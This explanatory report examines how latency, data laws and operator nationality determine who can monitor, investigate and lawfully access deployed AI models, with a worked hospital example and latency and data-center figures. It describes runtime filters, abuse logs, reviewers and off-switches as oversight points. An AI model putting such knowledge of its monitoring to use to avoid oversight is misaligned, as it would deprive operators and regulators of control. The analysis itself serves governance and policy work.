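# How inference latency and location constraints shape who can monitor deployed AI

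## What does it mean to monitor a deployed AI system, and why does location matter?

A deployed AI system is a trained model in ordinary use, answering requests from people or other programs. Engineers call running a trained model "inference" to distinguish it from training. Large models need specialized chips, called accelerators, for inference, and these chips are usually in data centers that may be on a different continent from the user.

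Monitoring a deployed AI system means watching its inputs, its outputs and what it does in between, closely enough to notice misuse or malfunction. Whoever monitors it needs access to the machine it runs on, to its traffic, or to a record of that traffic. Each of these is in some country, subject to that country's law and controlled by some company. The choice of country depends partly on latency, the delay between sending a request and receiving the response, which grows with distance and so favors machines near users. It also depends on data laws and customer contracts, which can require machines or records to stay in a particular place.

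A deployed AI system involves four parties: the developer that trained the model, the operator that runs the data center or cloud service where the model answers, the business customer that builds the model into its own product or workplace, and the user who types the question. One company can fill two of these roles. OpenAI, the US developer of ChatGPT, runs the service when it sells access to its models directly, but Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models on its own cloud. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern inference, treats this division of roles as a result of deployment, since the company that trained a model is often not the one that serves it.

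### Three oversight tasks

Runtime monitoring means watching a model's inputs, outputs and actions while it is in use. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the company deploying a model can monitor or intervene at several points: the hardware, the user's interactions, the inputs and outputs, the model's internal computations, and its chain of thought, the reasoning that some models write out before answering. Some misuse looks harmless when each request is viewed alone. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) gives the examples of people who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate across accounts or disguise a threat as routine research. Detecting this misuse takes cross-interaction monitoring, which compares many requests and so needs stored data.

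Incident response begins once something has gone wrong. Somebody has to find the cause, stop the harm (for example, by blocking an account or withdrawing a model) and tell the people affected.

Lawful access means obtaining data or records through a legal power such as a warrant, a court order or a regulator's demand. Police, courts and regulators are normally outside the system, so they depend on records kept by someone inside it.

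*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) finds that regulations and standards typically place primary responsibility for monitoring on the organizations that develop, provide or deploy a system. These organizations use whatever operational data they can access, while users, auditors and public incident databases add reports from outside. Ansari examined twenty mechanisms for monitoring, verifying and controlling inference and found commercial technology already in production for fifteen, including an off-switch that suspends a running deployment. None of the twenty was adequate against a highly capable, state-level deployer that did not want to cooperate. For ordinary commercial services, then, effective monitoring depends largely on who is in a position to use these tools.

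### A hospital in Mumbai

Suppose a hospital in Mumbai uses a US developer's model to summarize patient notes. Doctors work in the hospital's own software, which passes each request to the developer. The hospital has asked that its content stay in India.

According to OpenAI's guide to data controls for business customers, the India region includes storage in India but not regional processing, the guarantee that inference happens in the chosen region. OpenAI offers that guarantee in the United States, in Europe and, for a short list of models, in the United Arab Emirates. It may process an Indian customer's text, and hold it temporarily, outside India.

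The hospital can still have inference done in India if it accepts a different operator and a narrower choice of models. On August 18, 2026, Amazon's cloud business, AWS, began offering two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, with all inference inside India. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock now supports OpenAI models in India* (2026), the service routes requests only among Indian data centers, such as those in Mumbai and Hyderabad. Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, has announced in-country inference through the same Amazon service, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Announces Expansion In India, AI Agent Claude Now More Accessible*.

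### The path of one request

A doctor pastes a patient's notes into an AI system and asks for a summary. The notes are still in plain text on the doctor's device and the hospital's server. Before the developer or the operator sees anything, the hospital can remove the patient's name, keep its own copy, or refuse to send the request.

The text then crosses the network encrypted. Telecom companies along the way can block the traffic and see its timing and size, but they cannot read it.

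Whoever controls the server that decrypts a request may be able to read it, and that server can be in a different country from the model. For its US and European addresses, OpenAI uses a service from the network company Cloudflare to keep decryption inside the chosen region. It documents no such arrangement for its Indian address, so the hospital's text may be decrypted outside India before it reaches a model.

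The input filter comes next. It is usually a smaller model that scores the text for signs of forbidden use, and it can stop a request before the main model runs. The company running the service controls the filter, and that company may not be the developer. Microsoft says in its data-privacy documentation that it checks prompts and answers for harmful content in real time on its own cloud. It also says that OpenAI has no access to these prompts and answers, and that the hosted models do not interact with OpenAI's services. If a hospital used an OpenAI model this way, Microsoft would monitor that use.

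When the request reaches the accelerators in a conventional set-up, the text sits unencrypted in memory while the model processes it. *OpenPcc* (2026), a paper on confidential model serving, describes two resulting exposures. A provider that controls its own serving machines can read everything, and if the provider rents a virtual machine from a cloud company, that company can inspect the machine's memory. An operator that never looks at content still has information about the workload. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) lists chip-hours, power draw and network use among the data that such companies already collect for commercial reasons.

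Confidential computing changes who can read requests at this step. The processors encrypt their own memory and give the customer cryptographic proof of which software they are running. *Security Model*, from the Canadian developer Cohere, describes a service in which requests become readable only inside the protected hardware, so neither Cohere's staff nor the cloud company can read them. The infrastructure operator can still stop or restart the machine and observe the timing and size of the traffic. The operator may therefore be able to stop a model but not see what it is doing. During an incident, it could shut down a service because of a complaint it cannot check.

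An output filter scores the model's answer before it is sent. If the model is an agent, meaning that it takes actions as well as writing text, it can also be stopped before it acts. For example, if the hospital let the model write in patients' records, the hospital's software could require a doctor's approval before each change, even if the developer's filters had allowed it.

By default, OpenAI keeps prompts and responses for up to 30 days so that it can look for abuse after the model has answered. But a customer that wants its data stored in India must first get approval for a setting that excludes its content from those logs, with narrow exceptions. By asking for Indian storage, the hospital therefore also reduces what OpenAI can review later. If the hospital uses OpenAI's models through Amazon, Amazon holds any logs kept for abuse detection. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* says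 that Amazon keeps traffic to most OpenAI models for up to 30 days if an automated classifier has flagged it, and does not share it with OpenAI.

Human reviewers come last and see little of the traffic. Microsoft lets authorized employees open only content that its system has flagged or that belongs to a potentially abusive pattern. They must use secure workstations and get a manager's approval each time. OpenAI may send samples of flagged content to outside contractors, so reviewers need not work for the company that offers the service. The user has usually received the original answer by this stage, but a reviewer can still affect later requests because the company can restrict or suspend the account.

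### Five meanings of "location"

When somebody calls an AI service "Indian" or "European", the claim may concern any of five facts.

One relevant location is where inference runs, though a promise about it can be narrow. The promise in OpenAI's *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* covers only the model's computation on graphics processors (GPUs). Routing a request or extracting the text from an uploaded PDF may still happen outside the promised region.

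Where data is stored is separate from where inference runs, and companies sell the two separately. Anthropic's *Deploy Claude confidently, wherever you are* distinguishes data residency, which covers where prompts and outputs are kept, from inference residency, which covers where Claude processes them. Under Microsoft's "Global" option, a request may run in any geography that hosts the model, while stored data, including the abuse log, stays in the geography the customer chose. On Amazon's service, when a request for one of the monitored models crosses regions, AWS stores any retained traffic in the region that processed it. An investigator who knew only where the inference ran would find the log there in Amazon's case but could easily miss it in Microsoft's.

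The location of reviewers matters too. For models deployed in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), Microsoft uses reviewers located there. It makes no equivalent commitment for India. If a reviewer abroad opens a record stored in India, the text has, for practical purposes, left the country.

Encryption can mean that where text is stored no longer determines who can read it, because encrypted text is of little use without the key. OpenAI lets some customers encrypt stored content with keys from their own key-management system. It has also developed a form of automated monitoring, Private Safety Processing, in which content stays on the customer's own infrastructure or under the customer's keys. When the software detects a risk, OpenAI receives only the type and severity of the problem unless the customer chooses to share the text, so a hospital with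 this arrangement would hold the evidence of its own incidents.

The remaining fact is where the operator has its headquarters. If an American company owns a data center in Mumbai, managers in the United States control it, and US courts can give those managers orders. Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, compiled 775 existing and planned data center projects outside the United States and found that US companies operated 18% of them, or 48% when weighted by investment. The weighted figure is rough because investment stands in for computing power, the researchers stopped collecting data in 2024, and they could not identify an operator for projects worth 36% of total investment.

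### A legal claim and practical control

International law recognizes several grounds on which a state may apply its law, and two matter most here. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate conduct, people and things within its borders. The *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, an influential summary of the subject, extends this to conduct abroad that has, or is meant to have, substantial effects at home. Under the nationality principle, a state may regulate its nationals, including companies, wherever they act.

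These principles produce several valid claims at once in the hospital's case. India has a territorial claim to the hospital, to the content stored in India and probably, through its effects on patients, to the model's behavior. If the inference runs in a third country, that country has a territorial claim to the machines. The United States has a nationality claim on the developer, and also on Amazon if the hospital goes through Amazon. No rule ranks these claims. Ryngaert (2015), in *The concept of jurisdiction in international law*, notes that international law has no rule giving priority to the territorial state, though such priority may look logical, and that several states can each claim to be the territorial state when the activity is online.

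Enforcement is much more restricted than lawmaking. Ryngaert traces the limit to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not enforce its law on another state's territory without a rule permitting it. A state can seize property or arrest people within its own borders, but it generally needs the other government's help to do so abroad. When Ryngaert wrote, it was still unsettled whether the ban also covers remotely searching a computer in another country.

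A legal claim over data or machines does not by itself give a government control of them. According to Richardson and colleagues, whether a government can compel access to data or restrict the use of machines depends on its enforcement power, the company's cooperation and existing international agreements. Indian police with a warrant could enter a data center in Mumbai and carry out the disks. If the disks were encrypted and the keys were in California, the police would still need the company to cooperate or an American authority to compel it. What each authority can demand depends on the particular statutes.

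### The hypothesis

According to one simple theory, latency forces models to run close to their users, which concentrates deployment in a few countries, and those countries then decide who can oversee the models. If the theory is right, a government that wants oversight should try to attract data centers, because it has little hope without them.

Each link could fail. A need for proximity might just as well scatter machines as concentrate them, since users live everywhere. It would concentrate them only if most of the demand were in a few places, or if only a few places had the chips, electricity and capital to serve it. If a distant model responds quickly enough for most purposes, the need for proximity is weak, and any concentration has other causes. The last link is already doubtful in the hospital's case. Moving from OpenAI's own service to Amazon's would bring the inference within reach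 of Indian police, but it would also give any abuse log to a second American company and leave OpenAI, which knows the model best, without a copy.

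## How close to its users does a model have to run?

For most current uses, a model can run on another continent and its users will barely notice. Distance adds a minimum delay that faster servers can't reduce, but a chatbot usually takes far longer to write its answer than the signal takes to travel. Distance matters more for very short answers and spoken conversation, and it matters most when a model controls a machine in real time.

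### The speed-of-light floor

Light travels through optical fiber at about 200,000 km per second, two-thirds of its speed in empty space. A request has to reach the server and the response has to come back, so every 100 km between user and server adds at least 1 millisecond (ms) to the round trip. Sydney is about 15,700 km from the data centers of northern Virginia, so a round trip between them takes at least 157 ms.

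Real signals take longer because cables go around coastlines and the equipment along the way adds delay. Microsoft publishes median round-trip times between its cloud regions. The table compares the floor for four routes to Virginia with Microsoft's medians for the 30 days to June 29, 2025.

| Route to Virginia | Distance | Floor | Measured median | Measured ÷ floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| London | 5,900 km | 59 ms | 79 ms | 1.3 |
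| São Paulo | 7,700 km | 77 ms | 119 ms | 1.5 |
| Mumbai | 12,900 km | 129 ms | 237 ms | 1.8 |
| Sydney | 15,700 km | 157 ms | 201 ms | 1.3 |

Mumbai is closer to Virginia than Sydney is, but its signals take longer because the cables from India do not follow the direct line, which crosses Russia and the far North Atlantic. The Sydney figure looks about right, since a test outside Microsoft's network, *Sydney, Australia → Ashburn, USA RTT* (2026), averaged 189.7 ms over 50 signals in October 2026.

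These times are for connections between data centers, and people at home or on a phone wait a little longer. In the last quarter of 2025, round trips to a mix of servers took 25 ms on US fixed lines and 51 ms on mobile networks, according to Fierce Network's *A reality check on AI latency*. The route a cloud company chooses can affect latency more than distance does. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) compares two companies that rent out chips in Texas. One responded in 80 to 100 ms, while the other took 200 to 400 ms because it sent every connection through proxy servers in Virginia.

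### What a response time consists of

Models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The total time to answer a request is roughly

T = k × RTT + Q + P + N × t

RTT is the round-trip time and k is the number of round trips needed before the answer can start. Q is the time spent queueing for a free place on the chips. P is the time spent on prompt processing, or prefill, in which the model reads the whole input before it writes anything. N is the number of tokens in the answer and t is the time each one takes. Cisco's *A Day in the Life of a Prompt White Paper* (2026) uses nearly the same formula, with N − 1 in place of N because prompt processing produces the first token.

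A new connection usually needs three round trips: one to connect the two computers, one to set up encryption, and one to send the request and begin receiving the answer. ComputeSDK's *Anthropic AI Gateway Benchmark* reports 87 ms for the first, 88 ms for the second, and then 768 ms until the first byte of the response, most of which is server processing time. Software that keeps its connection open skips the first two trips on later requests.

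Suppose someone in Sydney connects to a model in Virginia and asks for a 500-token answer, which is a few paragraphs. The three network round trips take at least 0.47 seconds, and generating the answer takes 10 seconds at 20 ms per token. With round trips at that minimum, moving the model to Sydney would cut the total time by less than 5%. At Microsoft's measured speeds, the three round trips take 0.6 seconds from Sydney and 0.7 seconds from the hospital in Mumbai.

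A user's distance from the server delays the start of an answer but does not slow the rest of it, because the server sends each token without waiting for a reply. Distance would slow every token if the model itself were spread over distant servers. *Optimizing Resource Allocation for Geographically-Distributed Inference by Large Language Models* (Sun, He and colleagues, 2025) analyzes a set-up in which every token makes a round trip to every server in the chain. With one server across the Pacific, 500 tokens would spend at least 78 seconds in transit. The chips that run one model therefore have to be close to each other, though the user can be far away.

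Most chat services stream: they display the answer while the model is still writing it. Agrawal, Kedia and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating Performance of LLM Inference Systems*, put typical reading speed at 6 tokens per second. A model that takes 20 ms per token writes 50 per second, so the reader never catches up. Readers do notice the blank screen before the answer starts, which is why engineers focus on time to first token, the delay before the first output arrives. Lyu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *FairBatching*, add that many applications hold back a few tokens and release them at a steady rate, which hides small delays later in the answer.

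Distance looks more important when measured by its effect on the time to first token. Cisco's example of a realistic time is about 350 ms: 120 ms of queueing, 10 ms to convert the text into tokens, 180 ms of prompt processing and 40 ms of network delay. If the user were in Sydney and the model in Virginia, network delay would rise to about 200 ms, or 39% of the wait, even over an open connection. The user would still see text after about half a second.

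### Measurements from several continents

The large models that companies now sell are slower to start than Cisco's example. The *Bedrock + Mantle Benchmark Report*, hosted on an Amazon staff site, recorded about 50,000 successful requests to 15 regional addresses of Amazon's model service on June 30 and July 1, 2026. For the five models that worked at every address, the average time to first token ranged from 1.49 seconds in London to 1.96 seconds in Singapore. Geography explains only part of that gap. Claude Opus 4.8 took 2.49 seconds through the Mumbai address and 2.60 seconds through the one in Ohio. The report does not state where the test computer was. Amazon may also forward a request from one region to another, so inference did not necessarily happen in the region of the address.

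Martin and Dogar (2026), in *WANSpec*, controlled distance better. They sent very short prompts from seven Amazon regions around the world to an older model, Claude 3 Haiku, in six regions, and collected more than 900,000 first-token times in August 2025 and January 2026. The median time rose with distance, as expected. But for senders in London, Virginia and Oregon, delays among the slowest 5% of requests were smallest when the requests went to another continent. Connection times stayed steady throughout, so the likely cause was a queue for chips in the busy regions, which can make a nearby server slower than a distant one that is free.

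Many other sources of delay, including prompt length, can vary by more than the time data takes to cross an ocean. Epoch AI, a research group, measured how the time to the first token grows with prompt length. For two GPT-5.6 models and two Claude 5 models, with reasoning switched off, adding 10,000 tokens to a 100,000-token prompt added between 0.07 and 0.22 seconds. That is about the range between a network round trip from London to Virginia and one from Sydney to Virginia. For the newer GPT-6 Astra, Epoch's fitted curve predicts a wait of about 3.6 seconds on a 100,000-token prompt. If the Mumbai hospital's software sent a patient's full history when the last few visits would do, it could easily lose more time than it would gain from using an Indian server.

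Response time also depends on load. In *What Limits Agentic Systems Efficiency?*, Bian, Yan and colleagues (2025) sent the same question to several companies every hour for five days in July 2025. Llama-3.1-405B took between 6.5 and 450 seconds to finish. They also tested OpenAI's priority processing, which costs more. It cut GPT-4o's average time from 9.4 to 5.1 seconds. That 4.3-second saving is about 21 times what a customer in Sydney would save by avoiding one round trip to Virginia.

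Distance matters even less when a model writes out a chain of thought before answering. Artificial Analysis' *Language Model API Performance Benchmarking Methodology* includes reasoning time in the wait for the first token of the answer. A model that writes 1,000 tokens of reasoning at 10 ms each keeps the user waiting 10 seconds, wherever it runs.

Some industry targets look strict compared with these figures. The network-testing company Ookla sets a latency target of 50 ms for text-based models, and Computer Weekly reports that Spain missed it with 50.2 ms. Nobody reading a chatbot's answer could detect a difference of 0.2 ms, or even 20 ms.

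### Voice

Conversation allows less delay. People typically leave about 200 ms between one speaker's turn and the next, so a network round trip from Sydney to Virginia uses up the whole gap, even without the model's processing time.

But the models themselves are not yet that quick. llmlatency.dev (2026) tests 46 AI model providers from four regions, and the shortest first-token time in its October 18, 2026 snapshot was 440 ms. A voice system that turns speech into text, sends the text to a model and reads out the reply can start talking when the first sentence is complete, so LiveKit's *Benchmarks* measure the time to that point. The service in ComputeSDK's test had a median first-token time of 775 ms on an open connection and then produced 44 tokens per second. At those speeds, a 15-token opening sentence would be ready after about 1.1 seconds, not counting the time to convert speech to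 text and back.

A caller might notice an extra 200 ms on top of that, but it would not be the main reason the conversation felt slow. Distance would matter more with a model that takes in and produces speech directly and starts replying within, say, 300 ms. A caller in Sydney would then wait 500 ms for a reply from Virginia, 40% of it because of distance, and a developer would have good reason to look for a server in Asia or Australia.

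### Robots

A robot that adjusts its movements 100 times per second has 10 ms for each cycle. In that time it must send its sensor readings, get a decision and act on it. Light can cover 1,000 km of fiber and return in 10 ms, so the server has to be within that distance even if computation takes no time. If the computation takes 8 ms, the limit falls to 200 km.

Real networks are much slower over short distances than the floor suggests. Microsoft's London and Paris regions are only about 340 km apart, but the median round trip between them takes 11 ms. Ordinary internet access is also slow. According to Fierce Network, even the minimum latency in late 2025 averaged 12 ms on US fixed lines and 27 ms on mobile networks.

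Companies that build local network facilities emphasize the importance of low latency. Bryan (2026), in *Why AI Inferencing Demands a New Network Geography*, interviews Hunter Newby, who wants carriers to guarantee delivery within "latency zones", starting with less than 1 ms for 50 miles of fiber. Newby's partner, the nonprofit Connected Nation, argues in its white paper *From Megabits to Milliseconds* that human perception has so far hidden the problem and that machines will expose it. The two are building internet exchange points, where local networks pass traffic to each other, so they have an interest in the answer. The white paper also describes the popular application that would need such speeds as still to come.

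Their physics is sound, but it has little bearing on where large models have to run. Even the 440 ms that llmlatency.dev recorded would last 44 cycles of a 100 Hz loop, so a large language model of that speed cannot run the loop even from the next room. An engineer would put a small, fast controller on the robot and have the large model set goals every few seconds, which it could do from far away.

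### Do agents need servers nearby?

An agent calls a model repeatedly, often waiting for one result before making the next request. Companies with servers close to users argue that this multiplies the delay. Akamai runs one of the largest networks of such servers and sells computing on it. In Akamai's *The Hidden Cost of Centralized AI Inference*, product executive Jon Alexander points out that an extra 100 ms on each of 100 loops adds up to 10 seconds.

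The multiplication is correct, but it omits the time spent generating text, which grows by the same factor. If each of the 100 calls produces 500 tokens at 20 ms per token, generation takes 1,000 seconds, or nearly 17 minutes. Akamai's 10 seconds would add 1% to that. A round trip from Sydney to Virginia on every call would add 20 seconds, or 2%. Careless software that opened a new connection for each call would add a minute.

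Alexander also says that an agent spends up to 90% of its time on things other than running the model, such as calling outside services and fetching data. Bian and colleagues tested a web-browsing agent and found that fetching and reading pages took up to 53.7% of its running time, with a median of about 6 seconds per page. Six seconds is enough for around 30 round trips between Sydney and Virginia, so most of the delay must come from slow websites and page processing, which moving the model closer to the user would not speed up.

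Delay also depends on which parts of the system are far apart. Cisco's calculation separates the trip between user and agent, which happens once per task, from the trip between agent and model, which happens on every call. If a developer runs the agent's software in the same data center as the model, a user in Sydney waits for one long round trip instead of 100. This works badly if the agent has to keep reading files on the user's own computer or operating equipment in the user's building. Akamai's design suits those cases because it puts the agent's software near the user. But even Akamai, which argues for nearby computing, keeps the large models in central locations, because it is hard to keep expensive chips busy when they are spread over hundreds of sites.

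### What happens as generation gets faster

The best argument for running models close to users is that the same network delay will make up a larger share of the total response time as models get faster. Cisco lists about 24 ms per token for Claude Opus 4.6 and 12 ms for GPT-5.4, but only 0.47 ms for gpt-oss-120B, an open model, on specialized hardware.

For a 500-token answer with 0.3 seconds of queueing and prompt processing, one 200 ms round trip from Sydney to Virginia takes up 1.6% of the total time at Opus 4.6's speed, 3% at GPT-5.4's, and 27% at 0.47 ms per token. The result is comparable in Cisco's example of an agent that makes 100 calls with a delay of 50 ms in each direction. The network delay is at most 10% as long as the inference on most current hardware, but 25% to 45% as long on the fastest. Cisco, which sells network equipment, concludes that inference will have to move closer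 to users.

The network accounts for a larger share of the wait on faster hardware, but the wait itself is shorter. On the fastest hardware, the 100-call agent would finish in about 74 seconds from Sydney, compared with 54 seconds from nearby. On ordinary hardware, it would take 17 minutes from either place. A business that competes on speed might pay to remove the extra 20 seconds, but most users would already be happy with the drop from 17 minutes. Developers also tend to use faster generation for longer reasoning, which reduces the network's share again.

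When answers are short, the network accounts for a larger share of the wait, even on ordinary hardware. Agrawal and colleagues report that in a 2024 record of coding requests to Microsoft's cloud, the median output was 8 tokens. At 20 ms per token, generating that output takes 160 ms, so a programmer waiting for a suggested line of code would notice a 200 ms network round trip.

The next table converts these examples into distances. It assumes that the network can use a tenth of the total time, with 0.3 seconds for queueing and prompt processing on each call. The exceptions are voice, where the network can use half of a normal conversational pause, and the robot, where it can use the entire cycle. The last column assumes that real routes take 1.5 times as long as the floor, as the four routes to Virginia do on average. For the robot, it instead uses the measured time between London and Paris.

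| Workload | Round trip allowed | Distance at the floor | Distance on real routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight batch job | Seconds or more | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Chat, 500 tokens at 20 ms | 1.1 s | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Agent, 100 calls of 500 tokens at 20 ms | 1.1 s per call | Anywhere | Anywhere |
| Spoken conversation | 100 ms | 10,000 km | 6,700 km |
| Agent, 100 calls of 500 tokens at 0.47 ms | 59 ms per call | 5,900 km | 4,000 km |
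| Code completion, 8 tokens at 20 ms | 51 ms | 5,100 km | 3,400 km |
| Robot control at 100 Hz | 10 ms | 1,000 km, before any computation | Under 340 km |

"Anywhere" holds even for awkward routes. One of the longest round trips in Microsoft's data, between South Africa and New Zealand, takes 393 ms.

Except for robot control, these limits allow a model to run in a different country from its users. A server in Dubai, about 1,900 km from Mumbai, could complete code for programmers in India, and by the table's standard a spoken assistant could run even farther away. If an Indian customer needs its model to run in India, the reason is usually something other than the time signals take to travel.

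## Does the need for low latency concentrate inference in a few countries?

A few countries hold most of the world's AI computing, but latency explains little of that. Language models can serve users from so far away that a small number of sites could cover the world, and many countries could host those sites. Which countries do so depends mostly on electricity, money, chips and US permission to export the chips.

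### What each force predicts

A company that cared only about latency would build just enough sites to bring every user within range. One site anywhere would be enough for overnight jobs and ordinary chat. Spoken conversation works over about 6,700 km on real network routes, so four sites, in Virginia, São Paulo, Dubai and Singapore, would cover nearly everyone outside New Zealand. Code completion has a range of about 3,400 km and would need roughly a dozen sites.

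The need for low latency should therefore spread servers evenly across regions, with some in Africa as well as Europe, but it doesn't determine which country in each region gets them. A server in Dublin, Paris or Frankfurt can reach all of Europe quickly enough, so a company could choose among the three based on tax rates.

The cost of accelerators weakens even this modest pull, because idle chips bring in no revenue. Suppose India and the United States each need 100,000 accelerators at their afternoon peak and 40,000 at night. If each country's chips serve only its own users, a company serving both has to buy 200,000. The two peaks are about ten hours apart, so around 140,000 might be enough if requests can go wherever chips are free. Some Indian requests would then spend an extra 237 ms traveling to Virginia and back, but the company would save the price of 60,000 chips.

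Electricity favors places with spare power and quick grid connections, even if few people live there. Chip supply favors the United States, home of the leading designer, Nvidia, and countries to which the US government allows exports. Capital favors rich countries and states with large investment funds. Data rules and contracts can counteract these factors by requiring servers in a particular country, however small its market.

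### Where cloud companies offer AI chips

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, is a census of where anyone could rent AI chips from large cloud companies in October 2023. It covers Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent. For each "cloud region", a group of linked data centers near one city, it records which Nvidia chips customers could use.

The six companies had 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the chips. China had 27 of the 101 and the United States had 22, together almost as many as the rest of the world. The table, calculated from the study's country counts, shows that the newer the chip, the fewer countries had it.

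| Nvidia chip | Launched | Regions offering it | Countries | US share of regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | 2017 | 81 | 27 | 21% |
| A100 | 2020 | 48 | 17 | 38% |
| H100 | 2023 | 9 | 2 | 89% |

Lehdonvirta and colleagues call the 17 countries with A100s or H100s the "Compute North", because those chips were suitable for developing AI models. Another 13 countries, the "Compute South", had only V100s, which were too slow for training large models but could run existing ones. The rest of the world was a "Compute Desert" with no AI chips from these companies.

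The researchers also interviewed ten experts, some of whom gave latency as a reason for the wider spread of V100s. A voice assistant works badly if its server is too far away, so cloud companies would want chips for inference near users. This is the study's best evidence that latency disperses inference, but the chips' ages could produce the same pattern. The V100 had been on sale for six years and the H100 for less than one. Lehdonvirta and colleagues suggest that new chips may reach the American market before other countries.

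Latency also poorly explains where companies put their cloud regions. Eight countries in western and northern Europe had regions with AI chips, although one or two sites could have served them all. South Africa was the only African country with any cloud region from the six companies, so Lagos was about 4,500 km from the nearest one on its own continent. Paying customers and national data rules explain this pattern better, since they give a company reason to build in several neighboring rich countries and little reason to build in West Africa.

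US export controls explain why China had no H100s, but other countries were free to buy them and mostly had older chips too. One explanation in the study is path dependence. Most early developers of large models were in the United States, so cloud companies put their best chips there, and developers elsewhere could send their training jobs there without losing much performance. Most inference can now be sent abroad just as easily. A bank in Lima that wants a chatbot doesn't need one of Peru's V100s if it can use a much better model hosted in Virginia.

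The census counts regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred accelerators counts the same as one with tens of thousands. For the same reason, *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (Prabhakar, R S and colleagues, 2026) warns against treating an ordinary cloud region as a large accelerator cluster. Better data would probably show greater concentration, because the experts expected American regions to have more chips of each type. The census also leaves out Google's own AI chips and the private clusters of companies such as Meta.

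### Where companies are building

Newer data centers depend even less on being near users, according to *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026). The paper describes a shift from dispersed sites, chosen for proximity and latency, to large clusters in places with plentiful power, good fiber connections and supportive governments. The researchers used language models to extract building plans from company reports, policy documents and news coverage, then projected electricity use to 2030 for Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle and Apple.

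More than 90% of these companies' projected AI capacity is in North America, Europe and the Asia-Pacific region. This is weaker evidence of concentration than it sounds, because those regions also have most of the world's income and a large majority of its paying AI customers. Companies that built near their customers could have a similar figure.

Fewer than ten US states and foreign countries account for nearly two-thirds of the projected electricity demand from data centers. In the study's middle scenario, Oregon, Virginia, Iowa, Texas and Ireland each use more than 15 terawatt-hours a year by 2030. Iowa has about three million people and Ireland about five million, so their data centers clearly serve users elsewhere. Both offer acceptable latency, since Iowa is in the middle of the United States and Ireland is close to the rest of Europe, but dozens of other places could too. Iowa and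 Ireland stand out because of their existing data center clusters, renewable power and government incentives.

Latency still has some influence. Chen and colleagues find that Google and Meta favor well-connected locations partly to reduce it, and that cloud companies generally care about it more than Apple does. The study does not cover Chinese companies, and its map depends on how accurately a language model classified the sites. For country-level figures, Chen and colleagues cite the International Energy Agency, which expects the United States and China to account for almost 80% of the growth in data center electricity use by 2030.

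Clusters can also outgrow their power supply. By 2030, data centers could use nearly half of the electricity generated in Ireland, while in Texas, Japan and Australia they would use less than a tenth. A company that can't get a grid connection in Ireland has to build elsewhere and may well choose a place farther from its users.

### Who operates the machines

Richardson and colleagues' review of 775 data center projects outside the United States is the broadest attempt to measure how often foreign companies operate them. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, the same question about each of 193 countries, ran other searches to follow up, and checked the results by hand. They found projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or sold cloud services from it.

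| Operator | Projects | Investment | AI projects | AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US company | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese company | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Other domestic company | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| Other foreign company | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies' projects tend to be the expensive ones. Companies from the host country run projects that account for only 11% of the investment, even though many governments pay for data centers to become independent of foreign technology.

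The researchers could not identify an operator for more than half of the projects, possibly because many were still being planned. If they had counted only investment with a known operator, the American share would have been 75%. Chinese projects are probably underrepresented because China publishes less about them. The data also predate several of the largest AI projects.

The dataset gives some indication of what limits building outside the United States. About 12% of projects were seriously delayed, were cancelled or struggled to find customers. Richardson and colleagues trace most of these setbacks to politics and regulation in the host country, or to shortages of money, energy, skilled people or chips. Every AI project with public information about its graphics processors used American designs, so even a locally owned data center usually depends on US export policy.

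The review also estimates how much of the world's computing the US government could claim authority over, either because the machines are on American soil or because an American company runs them. It starts from an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market research company, that the United States has 54% of world capacity. If American companies operate 48% of the remaining 46%, that adds 22 percentage points:

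0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) ≈ 0.76

With the 56% figure for AI projects, the total is 80%.

This calculation is more an illustration than a measurement. It assumes that a dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere, that planned projects will be built as announced, and that the sample represents the whole world outside the United States. Synergy's 54% also comes from a count of hyperscale data centers, the very large ones that the biggest cloud and internet companies use, and smaller sites may be distributed differently.

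The result depends heavily on the assumptions. The 76% total is based on counting every unidentified operator as non-American. If unidentified operators were American as often as the identified ones, the total would be about 88%. If instead a third of the capacity outside the United States were in China with no American operators, and the 48% applied only to the rest, the total would be 69%. Counting only data centers on its own territory, the United States would still have 54%.

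These numbers measure legal claims, not practical control, but they suggest that a server moved out of the United States often remains subject to an American legal claim.

### Regional options and prices

The regions that AI companies offer to customers are more recent evidence than either dataset. In November 2026, OpenAI guaranteed regional processing only in the United States, Europe and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The three models it offered in the UAE were all older than its GPT-6 family. In Australia, Canada, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom, as in India, OpenAI offered to store data in the country but did not guarantee that inference would run there.

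If proximity were the main concern, Australia and Japan would be among the first regions on OpenAI's list, because they are rich, have many users and are far from both America and Europe. But the list shows where OpenAI promises to keep requests, which is not necessarily everywhere it has machines. It could already run models in Tokyo without promising that Japanese customers' requests will stay in Japan. To promise that, it would need enough chips there to meet peak Japanese demand for every model on offer. A shortage of chips within each region would explain both the short list of regions and the short list of models in the UAE.

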